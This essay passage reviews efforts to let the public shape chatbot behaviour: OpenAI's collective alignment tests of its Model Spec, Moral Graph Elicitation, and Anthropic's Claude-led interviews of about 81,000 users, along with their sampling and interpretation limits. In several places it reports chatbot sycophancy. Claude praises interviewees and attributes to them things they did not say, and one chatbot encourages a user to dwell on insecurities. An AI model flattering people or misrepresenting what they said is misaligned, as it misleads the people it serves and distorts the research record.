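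OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec.

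The company looked for possible changes in two ways. In the automated method, a model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response when many more people take part.

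OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. Proposals to change the higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. The reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't see in individual answers, such as large-scale political manipulation.

This is a sensible reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have considered what happens when millions of people receive messages tailored to them. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It admits that it didn't check the final proposals with them and still needs better ways to let people weigh one principle against another.

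OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies that also involved around 1,000 people. The later *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback that OpenAI is investing in. It describes a consultation in which the public has no binding vote.

### Disagreement and the final decision

All four projects focus on what people have in common. OpenAI used preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Moral Graph Elicitation omits a conflict if no value can reconcile the two sides, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. That figure covers only conflicts that remained after the interviews replaced slogans with cards, so it probably understates how much participants disagreed.

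Huang and colleagues reply that there was little serious disagreement to lose. For the median statement on Polis, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were about 75 percentage points apart. Broad support also makes a ruleset harder for any one group to reject. This is a good argument for adopting popular rules, but users will still ask a chatbot about contested issues. Without rules for those issues, its answers depend on the rest of its training, which the public didn't influence.

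In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) recommend having many legitimate centres of oversight and letting communities adapt their own systems. The participants who favoured individual liberty and those who favoured the common good could then have different models. This works less well for indirect stakeholders, who have no say in which community's rules someone else's chatbot follows.

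The samples raise another question of legitimacy. Huang and colleagues recruited only people who had recently both read and talked about generative AI, because pilot studies without this screening produced more spam. The screening improved the data, but it also excluded people who know little about chatbots and may still be affected by them. In the mental health study, only 19 per cent of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in a national survey, so people who don't want chatbots handling a crisis at all were probably under-represented.

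Supporters can fairly answer that these consultations are more open than the usual alternative. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers, and describes the public ruleset as a step towards more democratic training. Huang and colleagues gave every participant an equal chance to propose statements and vote, published their data, and did not claim that the result was the will of the American public.

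Publishing a ruleset lets people criticise it, but doesn't show that participants would approve the final wording. *Chain of Alignment* has the best safeguard, a second public vote after GPT-4 and the experts had rewritten the objectives, but the public didn't vote on the rules. Developers could also show participants the final instruction and several answers it would produce. The participant who objected to "Religious Adherence" could then see it applied to a Muslim user and decide whether to withdraw the card.

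## Interviews conducted by AI with tens of thousands of people

Interviews have not been used in model training partly because they take so long to conduct. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher et al., 2025) explored whether language models could replace human interviewers. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 80,508 people in a week. At 10 to 15 minutes per interview, the same work would have taken one person roughly seven to ten years full-time.

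### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool, Anthropic Interviewer, with a test on 1,250 professionals. Researchers first write instructions for Claude with the study's goal, their hypotheses about the group being interviewed and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafts the questions and their order, and the researchers edit the plan. Claude then conducts each interview as a text chat, following the plan but basing follow-up questions on what the person has just written. Afterwards, a researcher works with Claude to answer the study's questions from the transcripts and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the answers by theme and counts how many people raised each one.

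The result resembles a semi-structured interview, but a single error could affect more conversations. The habits of 20 human interviewers differ and may partly cancel out. Claude works from the same instructions in every conversation, so if a hypothesis led it to nudge people in one direction, it could do so thousands of times.

For the test, Anthropic used crowdwork platforms to recruit 1,000 people from a range of occupations, plus 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. The interviews revealed circumstances that records of chatbot use would miss. In the general group, 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

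People's accounts didn't always match other evidence. In the interviews, 65 per cent described AI's main role as working with them on a task and 35 per cent as doing the task for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the two groups may differ, that users may edit answers after the chat ends, or that people see their use as more collaborative than it is. There were also mismatches within the interviews. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described times when AI had made the creative decisions.

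About 98 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97 per cent gave similar ratings for how well the conversation captured their thoughts. These ratings suggest that few people felt misunderstood, but the test did not compare the AI with human interviewers.

### The December 2025 study

For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to be interviewed by Claude, and people from 159 countries responded in 70 languages. Claude asked what they had last used a chatbot for, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It then asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or values.

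Claude also sorted the answers. It gave each person one main wish but could record several concerns.

| Most common wishes | Share | Most common concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, more strategic work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
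| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |

*From Anthropic.*

About 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, and 11 per cent expressed no concerns.

The follow-up questions changed what some people appeared to want. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. A Colombian office worker said that AI had freed up time one Tuesday to cook with their mother. But somebody who only wanted to finish their emails faster may have come up with a nobler purpose because Claude asked for one.

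The same people often expressed both hopes and fears. Those who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely to worry about becoming dependent on it. The order of the questions may have contributed, since Claude asked people for a wish and then for something that would go against it. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that the questions alone should have produced similar links across topics, whereas the links it measured ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected rate. The questions therefore probably don't explain everything. They could still have affected some topics more than others, particularly those with an obvious drawback, such as dependence in the case of emotional support.

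### Reasons without changed cases

Some participants published their transcripts, which show how Claude followed up on their answers. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a software developer wants to direct AI the way a conductor directs an orchestra, and dislikes tools that rewrite a user's instructions. When Claude asks why, the developer's objection turns out to be about control: "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?"

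In *what the ai*, a participant who makes games wants AI to add to human creativity without replacing it. Claude summarises this view and asks whether the summary is right. The participant mostly agrees, but adds that AI could replace people in boring work. This check is useful because the participant can correct the interviewer before anyone codes the answer.

Claude asked for reasons in both interviews but, unlike the plaza interviewers, never tested them by changing the case. It could have asked the developer whether a tool that showed the rewritten instructions before using them would be acceptable. The game maker objected to AI-generated art because artists received no compensation and because the artist's struggle was part of what gave a work meaning. Asking about a model trained only on art whose creators had been paid could have shown how much each objection mattered.

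Claude also praised answers and sometimes attributed things to people that they hadn't said. It called one of the developer's comments "beautifully articulated". When the developer described spending days in a bad mental state after a chatbot encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, Claude referred to them losing their "sense of self", which they hadn't mentioned. Two transcripts are too few to tell how common this is, but in both, the participant raised the danger to people's mental health only when Claude asked at the end whether it had missed anything.

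### Objections from qualitative researchers

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that an interviewer's life affects what people tell them. Somebody who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. Researchers can disclose their background, as Borning and Muller recommended, whereas Claude has no life history to disclose. Cotter and colleagues add that Claude still isn't neutral, because it can reflect the assumptions of its training data and developers.

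The critics are right that a chatbot can't draw on shared experience. This matters most when researchers want to understand a way of life, and may matter less when a developer wants to know why someone prefers one kind of answer. Their most practical objection is that Anthropic did not specify the instructions behind the follow-up questions. Publishing them would let outsiders change one instruction, repeat the interviews and see whether people answered differently. Anthropic did release the transcripts from the earlier test and acknowledge that its interpretation reflected the questions it chose and the patterns it looked for.

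Interviews can also change the researchers. *Compacting*, an essay on the study, compares it with a World Bank project from the late 1990s, in which almost 400 people gathered the views of about 60,000 people living in poverty. A note-taker in Bosnia cried during a discussion, and researchers in Uzbekistan said the work gave them a new sympathy for their own people. Anthropic's staff were also moved by what they read, but humans probably never read most of the transcripts.

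### People outside the conversation

Everyone in the December study already used Claude. *Before You Cite That Study* points out that Anthropic interviewed Claude users because it had access to them, and recommends asking whether a sample's bias matters for a particular claim. The bias matters little for the claim that some users fear dependence, but a great deal for the finding that 67 per cent of participants viewed AI positively, since people who tried Claude and disliked it had mostly stopped using it. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. Customers may be reluctant to criticise a product while talking to it, or may be blunter because no employee is listening.

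The number of participants also varied widely by region, with about 23,000 from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe, but only about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa. *Compacting*, citing the study's appendix, reports that Claude interviewed 112,846 people and Anthropic discarded about 32,000 interviews as spam, jokes or extremely short answers. Removing spam is sensible, but discarding very short answers could also exclude people who don't want much from AI.

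None of the main questions were about people affected by somebody else's use of AI, though some participants brought them up. In *Anthropic Research Study*, another published transcript, a critic of generative AI describes how easily someone can turn a stranger's Instagram photos into pornography. The stranger is an indirect stakeholder, and could take part in the study only if they were also a Claude user who accepted the invitation.

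### Asking the American public

A separate survey, the Anthropic Public Record, partly addresses the sampling problem. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who didn't use AI, in November and December 2025. The company weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity.

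The survey suggests that interviewing only users understates people's worries. Of people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who didn't use AI at all. Similarly, 46 per cent of daily users at work worried about depending on AI for thinking, compared with 62 per cent of people who never used it at work. Only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed.

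These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the interviews. In the survey, 64 per cent of people worried about job losses, but they chose from a list of 20 harms, whereas interview participants had to think of the subject themselves. For hopes, nearly half the public put curing disease among their top three from a list of 17, while Claude recorded only one main wish per interview participant.

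The survey therefore covers people the interviews missed, but doesn't give their reasons. It doesn't show, for example, whether someone who fears for their job is thinking of their income, their children's prospects or the quality of the work AI would do. Anthropic could interview a few hundred of the people who never use AI, though it might need human interviewers to persuade them to take part.

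### Claude's reading of the answers

According to the study's appendix, quoted in *Compacting*, researchers validated Claude's classifiers by hand and derived the categories from groups of similar answers. As in the plaza study, such checks don't show that the categories are the right ones. Participants didn't approve their own categories, whereas people in Moral Graph Elicitation could ask for changes to the card that represented them.

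Definitions can change the results considerably. In the main list of concerns, 27 per cent of participants worried about unreliable answers. The figure was 37 per cent in the analysis of conflicting hopes and fears, where Claude counted anyone who discussed the problem in substance anywhere in the interview. Both figures may be correct, but a company that ranked its priorities by such percentages would need to know which definition it was using.

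The method is less reliable when Claude infers facts that nobody asked about. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and could assign a career stage to only about half of them. It also rated how much AI had improved their productivity on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1, but 42 per cent of participants had given no clear indication.

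flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that satisfied customers were over-represented and that Claude was marking its own interviews. By its count, 61 per cent of participants had no occupation label, Claude had guessed the occupation of another 28 per cent, and only 11 per cent had stated theirs explicitly. Anthropic had conceded that its users might be unusually positive and that Claude's inferences could be wrong, and recommended confirming the results with direct questions. It launched a survey about AI and work in April 2026, which Anthropic (2026) describes in a later report. Independent coders could also mark a random sample of the interviews without seeing Claude's answers, which would test the charge of self-marking more directly.

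### Comparisons with human interviewers

The evidence on the depth of AI-led interviews is encouraging but indirect. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) reports that people wrote 142 per cent more words in AI-led interviews about what gives life meaning than in ordinary text boxes, though they may write more just because they get more questions. Doctoral students in sociology judged the interviews comparable to those of an average human expert, but they were estimating what an expert would have achieved.

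In market research, Insight Platforms' *AI Moderated Research on Research* compared people's reactions to human and AI interviewers. Software that analyses facial expressions measured joy at 18.4 per cent with human interviewers and 6.2 per cent with AI. Average heart rate was 81 beats per minute with humans and 75 with AI. Contempt, confusion and stress did not differ meaningfully. People seem to enjoy talking to a person more, but facial expressions and heart rate are weak evidence of whether they gave their real reasons.

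Anthropic's researchers wrote in the appendix that participants described grief, mental health crises and money troubles that the company's human interviewers rarely hear about. They suggest that such things are easier to admit when no person is listening. A reader commenting on *What do you want from AI?*, another essay about the study, disagreed. This reader had received equally personal answers to simple open questions in large surveys they ran inside products, without any AI interviewer.

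An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a text box, with the same main questions for everyone. Independent readers could then count the personal disclosures, distinct reasons and leading follow-up questions. OpenResearch, an institute developing AI-led surveys, says that early research points to better data but that researchers haven't yet agreed on standards for preventing bias or keeping interviews comparable.

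### Whether the interviews changed Claude

At the end of both complete transcripts, Claude told participants that Anthropic would use the findings to build Claude in a way that reflected what it had learned. Anthropic says it will use the December responses to improve its models and services, and its supplemental privacy policy allows the company to train models on interview data.

Permission doesn't show that any training took place. In its report on the interviews, Anthropic says they inform how it builds Claude, reinforced work it was already doing and raised new questions. It also announced a further study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time. None of these statements identifies a change in training, so outsiders can't tell whether the interviews altered any model.

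Anthropic has given more detail about its analysis of people's conversations with Claude. It used a sample of about 639,000 conversations to examine how people ask for personal guidance. It also describes training data on personal guidance for the models Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version.

Conversations are easier to use than interviews because they already contain requests and answers. A developer can't tell from someone's wish for more free time which of two replies to reward. Some complaints are more useful. One American told the interviewer that Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and should have been more critical. A developer could write similar requests and reward answers that question the user's account. But 11.7 per cent of participants complained that AI was too restricted,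 and 10.8 per cent that it was too agreeable or permissive. The developer would also have to find out when people want a chatbot to challenge them and when they want it to do as they ask.
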